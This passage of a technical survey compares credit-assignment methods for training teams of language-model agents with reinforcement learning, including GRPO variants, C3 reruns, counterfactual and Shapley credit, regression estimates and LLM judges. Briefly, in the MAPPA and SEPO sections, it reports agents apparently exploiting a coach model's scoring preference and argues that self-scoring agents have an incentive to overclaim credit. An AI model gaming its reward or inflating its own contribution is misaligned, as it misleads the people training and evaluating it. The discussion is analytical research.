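The gains from AT-GRPO vary widely by task. It greatly improved results on Sokoban but did no better than ordinary GRPO on Plan-Path. On CodeContests and OlympiadBench, it mostly avoided the drop in scores that ordinary GRPO caused, ending within half a point of the untrained team. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 24-point gap between ordinary GRPO and AT-GRPO with separate weights is about seven problems. AT-GRPO also continues from the best candidate, so agents train on better histories than they will see at deployment, and some of the difference may come from this rather than from the grouping.

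The agents learned distinct roles. On Plan-Path with a 1.7B model, a jointly trained pair scored 96%, but swapping their roles reduced the score to 6%.

### Sub-agents with unequal workloads

In other teams, some agents act more often than others. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a main agent that plans the research and calls a sub-agent to search the web. The main agent might call it twice in one run and ten times in another. Their method, M-GRPO, gives each agent its own baseline. It compares the main agent's reward with that agent's average reward over eight runs, and the reward for each sub-agent call with the average over all sub-agent calls for that question.

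To keep the batches the same size, M-GRPO uses eight sub-agent calls from every run. If a run has two, the trainer duplicates them at random until there are eight, so each counts about four times. If a run has ten, the trainer drops two at random. Runs with many calls therefore don't dominate the sub-agent's training.

The sub-agent's reward is 10% for correct formatting, 40% for the team's final answer and 50% for a language model's rating of its work. The shared outcome can still outweigh a large difference in quality. If ratings go from 0 to 1 and every call is formatted correctly, a good search rated 0.9 in a failed run earns 0.1 + 0 + 0.45 = 0.55, while a poor search rated 0.2 in a successful run earns 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.60. Hong and colleagues chose the weights as a compromise, since more weight on the outcome adds noise and more weight on the ratings lets the sub-agent pursue high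 ratings that don't help the team.

Hong and colleagues started from Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that training both the main agent and the sub-agent gave better results on three web-research benchmarks than training the main agent alone. They report learning curves averaged over three evaluation runs. The comparison supports training the sub-agent, but it doesn't test separate baselines against a shared one.

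### Search teams that compare unlike runs

The results for MHGPO, from *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems*, complicate the argument for identical prompts. MHGPO trains the team of rewriter, reranker and answerer, and all three roles share one Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model. Every role learns from the F1 score of the final answer, with penalties for bad formatting. The researchers compared three ways of forming groups of four:

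- In independent sampling, each agent writes four responses to the same input, and the trainer compares only those.
- In fork-on-first, the rewriter writes four sets of search queries and the team completes each one separately. The four rerankers and four answerers are then compared even though their inputs differ.
- In round-robin, the trainer picks at random which agent forks. Agents before the fork respond once, and the trainer compares them with runs on other questions.

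Fork-on-first takes 12 model calls per question. In round-robin, the probabilities of forking at the rewriter, reranker and answerer are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, which gives an average of 10.5 calls. A more expensive version of fork-on-first samples four final answers for each run and averages their scores. The table shows F1 scores after one pass through the HotpotQA training questions:

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
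|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained team | 21.5 | 22.4 | 8.0 |
| MAPPO, with a critic | 46.4 | 38.7 | 19.7 |
| Independent sampling | 45.6 | 38.1 | 18.4 |
| Fork-on-first | 49.4 | 39.1 | 21.6 |
| Round-robin | 49.7 | 39.4 | 21.1 |
| Fork-on-first, four answers per run | 50.9 | 40.4 | 22.7 |

Independent sampling makes the fairest comparisons but did worse than MAPPO on all three question sets. The researchers think this is because it doesn't account for how the agents affect one another. Another possible reason is that four answers based on the same passages are often equally right or wrong, so there is no difference in score to learn from. Answers based on different passages vary more in score, but training then sometimes penalises an answerer for bad search results.

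MAPPO used considerably more memory and time per step, and its training was noisier. The researchers suggest that a single critic was poorly suited to fitting three different roles. The gap widened when they removed the formatting penalties and kept only the final score. MAPPO's F1 on HotpotQA dropped to 35.0 and its rewriter produced about ten sub-questions at a time, while round-robin reached 45.1 with about six. This is good evidence that a critic can perform poorly with sparse rewards, although a different design or more training might have improved the result.

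### Comparing candidates instead of whole runs

Another way to get a fair comparison group is to train only the agent that makes the final choice. *MAESTRO* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) had three agents each propose several solutions. A central agent, the only one trained, picked one solution and shared it with the others before the next round. The central agent sees all the candidates at once, so the trainer can compare them under a single prompt.

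The CLPO training method trains the model's choice separately from its explanation for that choice. If one of three candidates is correct, the average reward is 1/3, so choosing the correct one has an advantage of +0.67 and choosing either of the others has an advantage of −0.33. CLPO applies these advantages only to the tokens that state the choice and answer. A second loss trains the model to assign higher probability to the explanations for better candidates. Ordinary GRPO would apply the same advantage to the whole response, so a long or fluent explanation could get credit for a lucky choice.

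With an 8B Llama model, accuracy on AMC maths competition problems was 23.7% before training, 26.3% with GRPO and 28.5% with CLPO. On GSM8K, the scores were 87.0%, 88.7% and 89.3%. CLPO improves credit assignment within one agent's response, but it doesn't train the agents that propose solutions.

### One scale for agents with different rewards

Even when every agent gets the team reward, the agents can have different average rewards, because they don't all act in the same runs. In the *Dr. MAS* search team, a verifier decides whether the team needs more information. If so, a search agent looks for it; otherwise, an answer agent replies. The search agent therefore acts more often on difficult questions, which the team more often gets wrong.

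Ordinary GRPO standardises all rewards with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group of runs. Agent $k$'s contribution to the gradient from one action is $\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}z$, where $z$ is the gradient of that action's probability ratio. To find its typical size, the researchers square it and average over the actions of agent $k$. If $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over those actions, then

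$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[(R-\mu)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_k\big[(R-\mu_k+\mu_k-\mu)^2\big]=\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2$$

The cross term disappears because $R-\mu_k$ averages to zero. The mean squared gradient is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[\lVert z\rVert^2\big]\,\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}+\Delta_k$$

where $\Delta_k$ is a correction for any correlation between the reward and the size of $z$, which the researchers found to be small in practice.

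Suppose four of five runs succeed, so that $\mu$ = 0.8 and $\sigma$ = 0.4. The search agent acts once in one of the successful runs, three times in the failed run, and not at all in the others. Its average reward over those four actions is $\mu_k$ = 0.25, with a variance of 0.1875. The multiplier is (0.1875 + 0.3025)/0.16 = 3.1, so the gradient is about 1.75 times its normal size. The search agent's average advantage is −1.4, which discourages searching in general, even though the team searched because the question was hard.

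Dr. MAS uses $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ instead, which makes the multiplier exactly 1. The search in the successful run now gets an advantage of +1.73 and the three in the failed run get −0.58 each, averaging zero. If the search agent acts only in failed runs, all its advantages are zero, so it isn't penalised for hard questions but also learns nothing from them.

In one experiment with a search team of three separate Qwen2.5-7B models, ordinary GRPO drove the search agent's gradient norm above 80 until the calculation broke down, and the team learned to stop searching. The team scored 28.0% with GRPO and 43.8% with Dr. MAS. In a group of five runs, no reward can be more than two standard deviations from the mean, so the multiplier can't exceed 4 and can't fully explain gradients this large. Overly large updates probably made later gradients worse.

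These are average accuracies in all eight settings:

| Task and model | Weights | Ordinary GRPO | Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | Shared | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | Separate | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | Shared | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | Separate | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | Shared | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | Separate | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | Shared | 41.5 | 42.5 |
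| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | Separate | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Dr. MAS helped every time, but the headline improvement of 15.2% on search is a relative figure, and about three quarters of it comes from the one team that collapsed. The other three search settings gained between 1 and 2.4 points.

Either part of the fix alone prevented most of the damage in the team that had collapsed. Using each agent's own mean raised the score from 28.0% to 39.1%, using its own standard deviation raised it to 42.9%, and using both raised it to 43.8%.

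### What comparing runs leaves unsolved

Per-agent normalisation corrects the scale of the updates, but all of an agent's actions in a run still get the same advantage. If the search agent makes four searches and only the third finds the missing fact, all four get equal credit. *Dr. MAS* lists credit assignment across agents and turns among the problems it doesn't solve. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) links such coarse credit to unstable training on long tasks. AT-GRPO and M-GRPO distinguish between actions more finely, but only by using a separate hand-designed reward for each role.

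Sampling also takes more compute on longer tasks. Zhang finds that generating rollouts already takes most of the training time. Liu and colleagues claim success for MAGRPO only on short tasks.

Groups are also least informative when a task is very hard. If a team succeeds 5% of the time and the reward is pass or fail, all eight runs in a group will fail 66% of the time. The team then learns nothing from eight complete runs.

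## The case for measuring what each agent contributed

By comparing whole runs, a trainer can learn which ones went well, but not which message made the difference. When a team communicates in text, the trainer can often find out by going back to one message, replacing it and letting the team finish again. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds a training method called C3 on this idea. Other methods remove an agent, fit a formula to past runs or ask a language model to assign credit. Each needs fewer reruns than C3 but relies on an assumption that C3 doesn't make.

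### When a rerun is a fair test

A rerun is a fair test of a message only if the saved transcript contains everything that affects what happens next. Let $\tau$ be the transcript so far, $S$ the complete state of the system and $a$ the message to test. The condition is

$$P(\text{what follows} \mid \text{do}(a), \tau) = P(\text{what follows} \mid \text{do}(a), S)$$

where $\text{do}(a)$ means that the trainer inserts the message itself. In other words, someone who knew the complete state could predict the rest of the run no better than someone who had only the transcript. Chen and colleagues' own teams meet this condition by design, because each agent's prompt contains only the task, earlier messages and fixed text. Later agents may still respond differently each time, but the trainer samples that randomness afresh, just as in an ordinary run.

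Hidden memory breaks the condition, because the trainer can't restore private notes that the transcript leaves out. Outside websites are even harder to restore. If an agent buys the last ticket to a concert, restoring the conversation doesn't put the ticket back on sale, so the rerun starts from a different situation. Developers can fix some of these problems by saving the agents' memory, the inputs, outputs and side effects of every tool, and each decision about who acts next. Chen and colleagues advise developers to assume that a system has hidden state, which removes C3's guarantee of being right, unless they can show otherwise.

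### How C3 scores a message

C3 works as follows:

1. The team attempts a task, and the trainer saves what each agent read before it wrote.
2. For one of the messages, the agent writes $n$ alternatives from exactly the same input.
3. After each alternative, the later agents finish the task $c$ times. The average final reward is $\hat Q_j$ for alternative $j$.
4. The trainer subtracts the average for the other alternatives:

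$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\hat Q_k$$

The result is the message's advantage, which goes into PPO's clipped objective. C3 needs no critic. Alternatives with more continuations have more weight in the baseline.

Chen and colleagues trained a two-agent maths team in which a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor writes the solution. For each problem, C3 samples two plans and has the Actor write four solutions to each. Suppose three solutions based on plan A are correct, but only one based on plan B:

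| Plan | Average reward | Advantage of the plan | Advantage of a correct solution | Advantage of a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | +0.50 | +0.33 | −1.00 |
| B | 0.25 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −0.33 |

The single correct solution to plan B gets the most credit, because the Actor's other attempts with that plan all failed. A wrong solution to plan A gets the largest penalty. If the trainer instead compared all eight whole runs against their average shared reward of 0.5, every correct solution would get +0.5. Plan A would also get −0.5 in the run where the Actor failed to use it well.

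This tree takes 10 messages (two plans and eight solutions), and the solutions also serve as the continuations that C3 needs to score the plans. Eight separate runs would take 16 messages, because each would need its own plan. In one training comparison, C3 used 37% fewer tokens than MAPPO, which is close to the saving in messages.

C3 leaves each alternative out of its own baseline. If the baseline were the average of both plans, plan A's advantage would be 0.75 − 0.50 = +0.25, half as large. In general, including an alternative in its own baseline multiplies its advantage by $(n-1)/n$, where $n$ is the number of alternatives.

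C3 gives an unbiased estimate of the advantage, $Q(h,a_j) - V(h)$. The continuations of alternative $j$ are independent samples of what can follow it, so $\hat Q_j$ averages to the true value $Q(h,a_j)$. The other alternatives come from the same policy, so their rewards average to $V(h)$. The difference therefore averages to the advantage. The trainer must fix the number of continuations in advance, because if it stopped sampling an alternative after a lucky success, that alternative's average would be too high.

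Unbiased credit still measures a message's value to the team as it currently behaves, so C3 would not lead two randomly choosing agents out of the trap in the Climb Game. Its advantage over a plain team reward, which is also right on average, is that it is less noisy.

### How much noise remains

Once the trainer has sampled the alternatives, the remaining noise comes from their continuations. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the final reward when the team continues repeatedly from the same message. The variance of the advantage is then

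$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{c} + \frac{\sigma^2}{(n-1)c}$$

The message's own average contributes $\sigma^2/c$ to the variance. The baseline contributes less when $n$ is larger, because it averages over more continuations. For a pass-or-fail task with a 50% success rate, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. Four alternatives with four continuations each give a variance of 0.083, or a standard deviation of 0.29. Splitting the same 16 continuations between two alternatives lowers the variance to 0.063, but the trainer has only two messages to choose between.

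Across six workflows of two to ten messages, Chen and colleagues measured noise between 0.90 and 1.07 times the prediction. The formula doesn't contain the number of agents, but long workflows still cause problems. If a trainer divides eight alternatives among five messages, at least one message gets fewer than two, and C3 has nothing to compare it with. More agents acting after a message can also make the final reward less predictable, which increases $\sigma^2$.

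Noise matters most when the alternatives have similar values. To test whether C3 could tell them apart, Chen and colleagues sampled four alternatives for the opening message of each workflow and four continuations of each alternative. They split each set of continuations into two halves and checked whether both halves gave the same ranking of the alternatives. Reliability is the average rank correlation between the halves, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The agents were untrained copies of Qwen3-4B.

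| Workflow | Messages | Reliability | Variance of true values | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 2 | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Three-agent chain | 3 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Two agents alternating twice | 4 | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Five-agent chain | 5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Ten-agent chain | 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

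Between the two-agent and ten-agent chains, the noise roughly doubled, but the variance of the true values fell by a factor of about 25 because the first agent's job changed. In the two-agent chain it writes the plan, which can be good or bad, whereas in the ten-agent chain it is a Reader that restates the problem before nine other agents act. One restatement is about as useful as another, so there is almost no difference in value to rank them by.

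These figures imply that the ten-agent chain would need roughly 100 continuations per half, instead of two, to match the two-agent chain's reliability. That is a lot of computation to use on a message whose wording hardly matters. Chen and colleagues tested only the opening message, so the result doesn't show that C3 fails throughout a long chain. Length alone doesn't determine reliability either, since two agents who alternate twice write more messages than the three-agent chain but had much higher reliability. The averages also leave out cases where either half gave all four alternatives the same score, which happens when the team always succeeds or always fails.

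### Removing an agent

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, ask what would have happened without the agent. Their method, CCPO, trains a Thinker that reasons about a maths problem and a Solver that reads the reasoning and answers. For each team attempt, the Solver also answers the problem alone. The Thinker's credit is the difference:

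$$\Delta = R_{\text{joint}} - R_{\text{solo}}$$

With rewards of 1 and 0, the Thinker gets +1 if the team is right and the Solver alone is wrong, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The trainer then rescales this credit and compares it with the credit from other attempts at the same problem. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to compare, so its reward instead combines the team's results with its own solo results. The team's results get more weight if the Thinker has been helpful in the past.

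Subtracting the Solver's solo reward is appealing because a Thinker that adds nothing should get no credit, but the solo attempt is a separate sample that doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. Suppose the team solves the same problem correctly twice, while the Solver alone is right the first time and wrong the second. The first Thinker message gets 0 and the second gets +1, purely because of luck in the solo attempts. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo reward leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged and can reduce its noise, but their comparison is with a reward that has no baseline. GRPO already subtracts the group's average, and compared with that, a separate solo result for each attempt adds noise to the Thinker's signal.

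These figures are the percentages of correct answers on MATH500, which resembles the training problems, and AMC23, a set of competition problems. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips the whole response's probability ratio instead of each token's.

| Training method and model | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
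| GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| GRPO, Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |
| GSPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.8 | 59.2 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| GSPO, Olmo3-7B | 87.0 | 84.4 | 82.5 | 80.0 |
| GSPO, Olmo3-7B with Qwen2.5-1.5B | 87.2 | 87.0 | 72.5 | 80.0 |

The evidence that CCPO beats a shared reward is weak. With GRPO, CCPO scored 1 to 2.2 points higher on MATH500 for every model, or 5 to 11 problems out of 500. With GSPO, it helped one team out of three. The AMC23 results range from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5, but that test has only 40 problems. Every score comes from a single training run, and CCPO used extra computation for the solo attempts.

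Chen and colleagues object for a different reason. Removing a message leaves an unfamiliar gap in later agents' prompts, which may itself make them do badly, and extra sampling can't correct this. To see how much the gap matters, they replaced the Reasoner's plan with an empty message on 150 maths problems in the three-agent chain. On the 52 problems where the later agents' answers depended strongly on the plan and the sampled plans differed in value, the team's success rate was on average only 0.02 higher with a normal plan than with none. The difference varied across problems, with the middle half ranging from −0.08 to +0.19.

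The objection is less damaging than it sounds for a method like CCPO, because the gap shifts the credit of every message an agent could have written at that point by the same amount. It therefore doesn't change which message gets the most credit. The gap would matter if a trainer compared the Thinker's credit with another agent's.

### Shapley credit and its shortcut

Removing agents one at a time also gives odd results when their work overlaps. Suppose a planner sends two workers to search the web, and both find the same fact, which is enough to answer the question. Removing either worker alone changes nothing, so both get zero credit, even though the team would fail if both were removed.

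The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this by considering every order in which agents could join the team. If $v(C)$ is the reward that a group of agents $C$ would earn, agent $m$'s share is

$$\phi_m = \sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{m\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|N|-|C|-1)!}{|N|!}\big(v(C\cup\{m\})-v(C)\big)$$

where $N$ is the set of all agents. With two workers, this is the average of what a worker adds when it joins first and when it joins second. In the example, a worker adds 1 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, so each gets 0.5. If instead each worker finds a different fact and the answer requires both, a worker adds 0 when it joins first and 1 when it joins second, which again gives 0.5.

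| What the workers find | Shapley value of each | Credit by removal, for each |
|---|---|---|
| The same sufficient fact | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two facts, both necessary | 0.5 | 1 |

The Shapley values always add up to the team's total gain, here 1, whereas the removal credits add up to 0 in one case and 2 in the other. The drawback is that calculating Shapley values exactly requires evaluating every possible group of agents, and the number of groups rises from four with two agents to 1,024 with ten.

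*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP. The name refers to the Shapley value, but in practice the method uses the shortcut from the right-hand column. It masks one worker's reply, has the planner answer again and takes the change in reward as that worker's credit. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. SHARP adds these credits to an equally weighted reward for the team's answer and a small reward for valid tool calls. Two workers with the same fact therefore both still get the team reward.

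One Qwen3-8B model acted as both planner and worker. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, it scored 50.76% with SHARP and 47.00% with MATPO, a similar method without individual credit, a difference of seven or eight questions out of 200. Crediting only the planner raised the score to 47.60%, and crediting only the workers raised it to 48.00%, so most of the gain required crediting both. Estimating the credit nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. The trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question, down from 9,100.

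After training with SHARP, removing a worker made the answer worse in 13% of cases and better in 4%. In the other 83% it made no difference. Some of those workers probably did nothing useful, but others may have duplicated another worker's output, and removing a worker doesn't show which was the case.

Any credit based on the final reward can also penalise a worker for a true statement. In one printed example, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that formal parties didn't exist yet. When the planner was rerun with that reply masked, it answered "Democratic-Republican". The researchers count this worker as harmful, which means that the anachronistic answer scored higher. The rerun measured the worker's effect on the score accurately, so the fault lay in how the answers were scored.

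### Estimating credit from a formula

Where checking an answer is expensive, a trainer may want to estimate credit without scoring any extra attempts. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, do this for agents that act in a fixed order. They assume that each agent's action adds its own amount to the team's reward:

$$\hat f(a_1,\dots,a_K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\varphi_k(a_k)$$

VDN makes a similar assumption, but COSAC fits the amounts $\hat\varphi_k$ by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small. The regression needs only the runs the trainer already has, but it requires a limited set of actions, so COSAC sorts messages into categories. For multiple-choice questions, a message's category is the answer it chooses. For code, the trainer turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups similar messages.

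An agent's credit has a direct part and an indirect part, because its message also influences what later agents do. Suppose a planner writes detailed and brief plans equally often. In the regression, a detailed plan adds 0.1 to the reward over a brief one, and tested code adds 0.4 over untested code. The coder tests its code 90% of the time after a detailed plan and 50% of the time after a brief one, or 70% on average. Since half the plans are detailed, the average direct contribution is 0.05, and the direct credit for a detailed plan is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. The indirect credit is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.08, which makes 0.13 in total. To estimate the indirect part, COSAC has the later agents write new continuations and scores them with the formula. It therefore needs fewer tests and other reward checks, but it doesn't reduce text generation.

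The sum fails when the value of one agent's action depends on another's. In a game that gave two agents a reward of 1 if both picked odd numbers or both picked even ones, and −1 otherwise, COSAC's average shortfall during training was 0.144, worse than MAGRPO's 0.104. Adding a term for every pair of actions reduced COSAC's shortfall to 0.084, but the number of these terms grows quickly as the number of agents and categories increases.

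Deshmukh and colleagues also used a simulated game in which they could calculate the correct credit exactly. With 16 agents and a reward that really was a sum, MAGRPO's mean squared error was 30 times COSAC's, and C3's was about twice COSAC's. But C3 learned more slowly than MAGRPO in teams of two to ten. All methods had the same number of reward checks, and C3 used many of its checks on continuations, so it made fewer updates. Accurate credit therefore doesn't guarantee fast learning if estimating it takes many reward checks. MAGRPO also learned slightly faster than COSAC with two agents, but COSAC was clearly ahead with ten.

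The tests with language models were small. Four Qwen3-0.6B agents answered ten science questions in turn, and when the reward required them to agree on the correct answer, their average reward over training was 0.721 with COSAC and 0.663 with MAGRPO. On ten programming tasks, a team of four averaged 0.948 with COSAC and 0.867 with MAGRPO. Deshmukh and colleagues describe this as 61% less regret, where regret is the average shortfall from full marks. One task accounted for 81% of the difference. On the other nine, the shortfall was still 24% smaller with COSAC, but COSAC did better on only four and worse on four. These scores measure how quickly the teams learned the training tasks, not how well they handled new ones.

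### Language models as judges

A trainer can also have a language model read the transcript and judge what each agent contributed. This avoids reruns, but the credit is then based on the model's opinion of what caused the result, without measuring how each agent affected it.

LLM-MCA, which Nagpal and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a language model as a centralised critic. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), the model replaces the trained networks of QMIX, VDN and COMA. It reads every agent's full history, identifies what each agent contributed and explains in words how it assigned credit. Unlike CoLLM-CC's critic, which learns from rewards, this critic relies on the language model's existing knowledge. The method therefore assumes that the model can tell from one run what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

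*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) provides some evidence that an imperfect judge can be good enough to train agents. A language model ranks how well each agent acted, and the trainer turns the rankings into individual rewards for classical agents. The agents learned faster and earned higher returns than with standard methods, even when some rankings were wrong. The rewards depend on whether the judged situation improves or worsens from one step to the next, which limits the harm from mistakes. The tasks were simulated environments such as Pistonball, where agents move a ball together, and judging a long technical conversation may be harder.

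*Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) describes MAPPA, a method for training teams of language models in which a model called the coach scores every action from 0 to 10. The coach sees the agent's role, what it read, what it did and any results or error messages from its tools. If the Modeler in a data science team crashes because a file is missing, for example, the coach can give the low score to the Data Engineer that should have saved the file. It can also give high scores to good steps in a run that fails, so the agents can learn from tasks they never solve.

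MAPPA assumes that the coach can trace a failure to its cause. Li, Ren and Yan argue that this is realistic because the coach is given tool results that some agents aren't, and because criticising an action is easier than choosing one. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the coach for a maths team and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the data science team. After training, the maths team based on Qwen3-4B improved from 49.2% to 66.7% on AIME 2025 and from 78.1% to 85.9% on AMC problems. The data science team's success rate rose from 50.0% to 66.7% (12 to 16 out of 24 attempts).

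These gains show that training with a coach can work, but not that the coach assigns credit well. The study includes no team trained on the final outcome alone. Each result also comes from one training run, and the researchers report the checkpoint that did best on the test problems, which inflates the scores.

With further training, the data science team's success rate on classification tasks fell from 56.2% back to the original 43.8%. On regression tasks, which involve predicting a number, success stayed at 87.5% and the predictions became more accurate. The coach had given every agent higher average scores on regression tasks, and Li, Ren and Yan suspect that the agents learned to exploit this preference. But the team was already better at regression before training, so some of the difference in scores may have been fair.

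In SEPO, which Li, Tian and colleagues present alongside CCPO, the Thinker and Solver each score their own contribution and their partner's. The trainer combines these scores into a share for each agent and compares the share with that agent's average over the group of runs. A verifier still decides whether the answer is right, which gives a reward of +1 or −1, and an unusually large share changes this by at most 0.2. If the answer is right and the Thinker's share is 0.6 instead of its usual 0.5, its reward is 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.02. If the answer is wrong, the same share gives −1.02, because a larger contribution to a wrong answer is penalised more.

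This assumes that the agents can assess their contributions and do so honestly. The limit of 0.2 is meant to ensure that the verifier's reward outweighs the shares, and it does when a group contains both right and wrong answers. But if every answer in a group is right, the rewards differ only because of the shares. GSPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns rewards such as 1.02 and 0.98 into advantages of +1 and −1. The agents' self-assessments then determine the whole update. If training also covers the part of the response that states the scores, an agent that usually succeeds has a reason to claim more of the credit.

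The results are as mixed as CCPO's. With GSPO, SEPO scored the same as a shared reward on MATH500 for Olmo3-7B, 0.2 points higher for the mixed pair and 1.4 points higher for Qwen2.5-1.5B. On AMC23, it scored 10 points higher than a shared reward for the mixed pair but 7.5 points lower for Qwen2.5-1.5B. These are also single runs, and Li and colleagues present SEPO as an empirical method with no guarantee that it assigns credit correctly.

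## Can a critic tell which message helped, and does it train better teams?

Researchers can rerun a team from a saved transcript and use the results as a standard for checking credit signals that take less compute, including a critic's forecasts. Chen and colleagues used C3's reruns to test how well a critic ranks alternative messages. They also trained teams with C3, MAGRPO and MAPPO and compared the results.

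How well a critic ranks messages doesn't necessarily determine how well it trains a team. A critic that ranks messages poorly can still reduce noise if it predicts which problems are hard. A team can also learn slowly from accurate credit if collecting it takes too many resources, as Deshmukh and colleagues found with C3 in their simulated game.

### Forecasts before and after a message

MAPPO uses a state-value critic, which predicts the return from the history alone. Suppose a planning agent could write plan A, which leads to a correct answer 75% of the time, or plan B, which does so 25% of the time. Both plans follow the same history, so the critic makes one forecast for both and can't rank them, however much training it gets. If it predicts 0.5, the plans' average advantages are +0.25 and −0.25. If it wrongly predicts 0.9, they are −0.15 and −0.65. Plan A is 0.5 ahead either way, and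 that difference comes entirely from the rewards.

Such a forecast can still be useful as a baseline. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, point out that an inaccurate forecast adds noise but no bias. The usual alternative, the group's average, is also noisy. On a task that a model solves half the time, the average of the other seven runs in a group of eight has a standard error of 0.19. At the start of a task, a critic has to predict the success rate more accurately than that to be the better baseline. Later in the run, the critic has an advantage because its input includes the text written so far, while the group's average stays the same.

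A state-value critic can rank messages if the trainer applies it after each one. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, rely on the identity

$$Q(s,a)=V(s\cdot a)$$

where $s\cdot a$ is the text so far with the new text $a$ added at the end. A perfect critic would predict 0.75 after plan A and 0.25 after plan B. The TD error in CoLLM-CC includes a forecast of this kind for the next turn, although by then the joint history contains both agents' responses. The ranking is only as good as the critic's forecasts.

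### How well a critic ranked plans

For their ranking test, Chen and colleagues used a critic that reads the history and a possible message, then predicts the reward. It consists of mmBERT-base, a text encoder with about 300 million parameters, and a small output layer. The agents were untrained copies of Qwen3-4B, which is more than ten times as large as the critic.

The test used plans written by the Reasoner in the two-agent maths team. At each of 500 decision points, the Reasoner wrote four plans and the Actor continued from each plan four times. Chen and colleagues trained the critic on 400 of these points. On the other 100, they compared its ranking of the plans with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations per plan.

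| Source of the ranking | Continuations per plan | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | 0 | 0.29 |
| C3 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Second, independent reference | 16 | 0.73 |

The averages leave out points where one of the rankings was a complete tie. This left 79 points for the critic and C3 and 88 for the second reference. On the 75 points that C3 and the references could all rank, C3 scored 0.70 and the second reference 0.76.

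Even a perfect ranking would score below 1 on this test because the reference is noisy. If two references agree at 0.73, the expected ceiling is roughly √0.73, or 0.85. Relative to that ceiling, C3 scores about 0.81 and the critic about 0.34, so the critic had learned only a little about which plans were better.

Chen and colleagues retrained the critic on two and four times as many rollouts, but the gap with C3 remained. Across the three amounts of data, the upper end of the critic's 95% confidence interval never exceeded 0.45, while the lower end of C3's interval was 0.59.

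However, the critic took much less computation to use, because it needed no continuations, while C3 needed 16 at every test point. The training objective may also have limited the critic's performance. A critic can predict rewards better by learning which problems are hard, but this doesn't help it choose between two plans for the same problem. Chen and colleagues tried six combinations of learning rate and output layer, all with the same encoder and the same kind of target. Training the critic on differences between plans might have produced better rankings.

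### Larger critics and critics that reason

A larger critic of the same kind might not have done much better. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict whether Qwen3-8B-Base would solve a maths problem, given part of its solution. They trained each size ten times. The average error was similar at every size and varied sharply between training runs.

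Shan and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is computational. A conventional critic estimates value in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. According to a widely held conjecture in complexity theory, some value functions need more sequential steps than any such network can perform, and adding parameters doesn't add steps. Their alternative, GenAC, uses a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. Its error was lower than the conventional critic's at every model size and fell as the model grew.

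They also tested how often each critic picked the best of several possible next steps:

| Candidates | Chance | Conventional critic | Reasoning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Reasoning alone was not enough to predict the smaller model's success accurately. When Shan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to do so, its mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for an 8B critic trained on the smaller model's results. Methods that use a general-purpose model to assign credit could have the same problem, because such a model may recognise a good plan but misjudge what a particular team will do with it.

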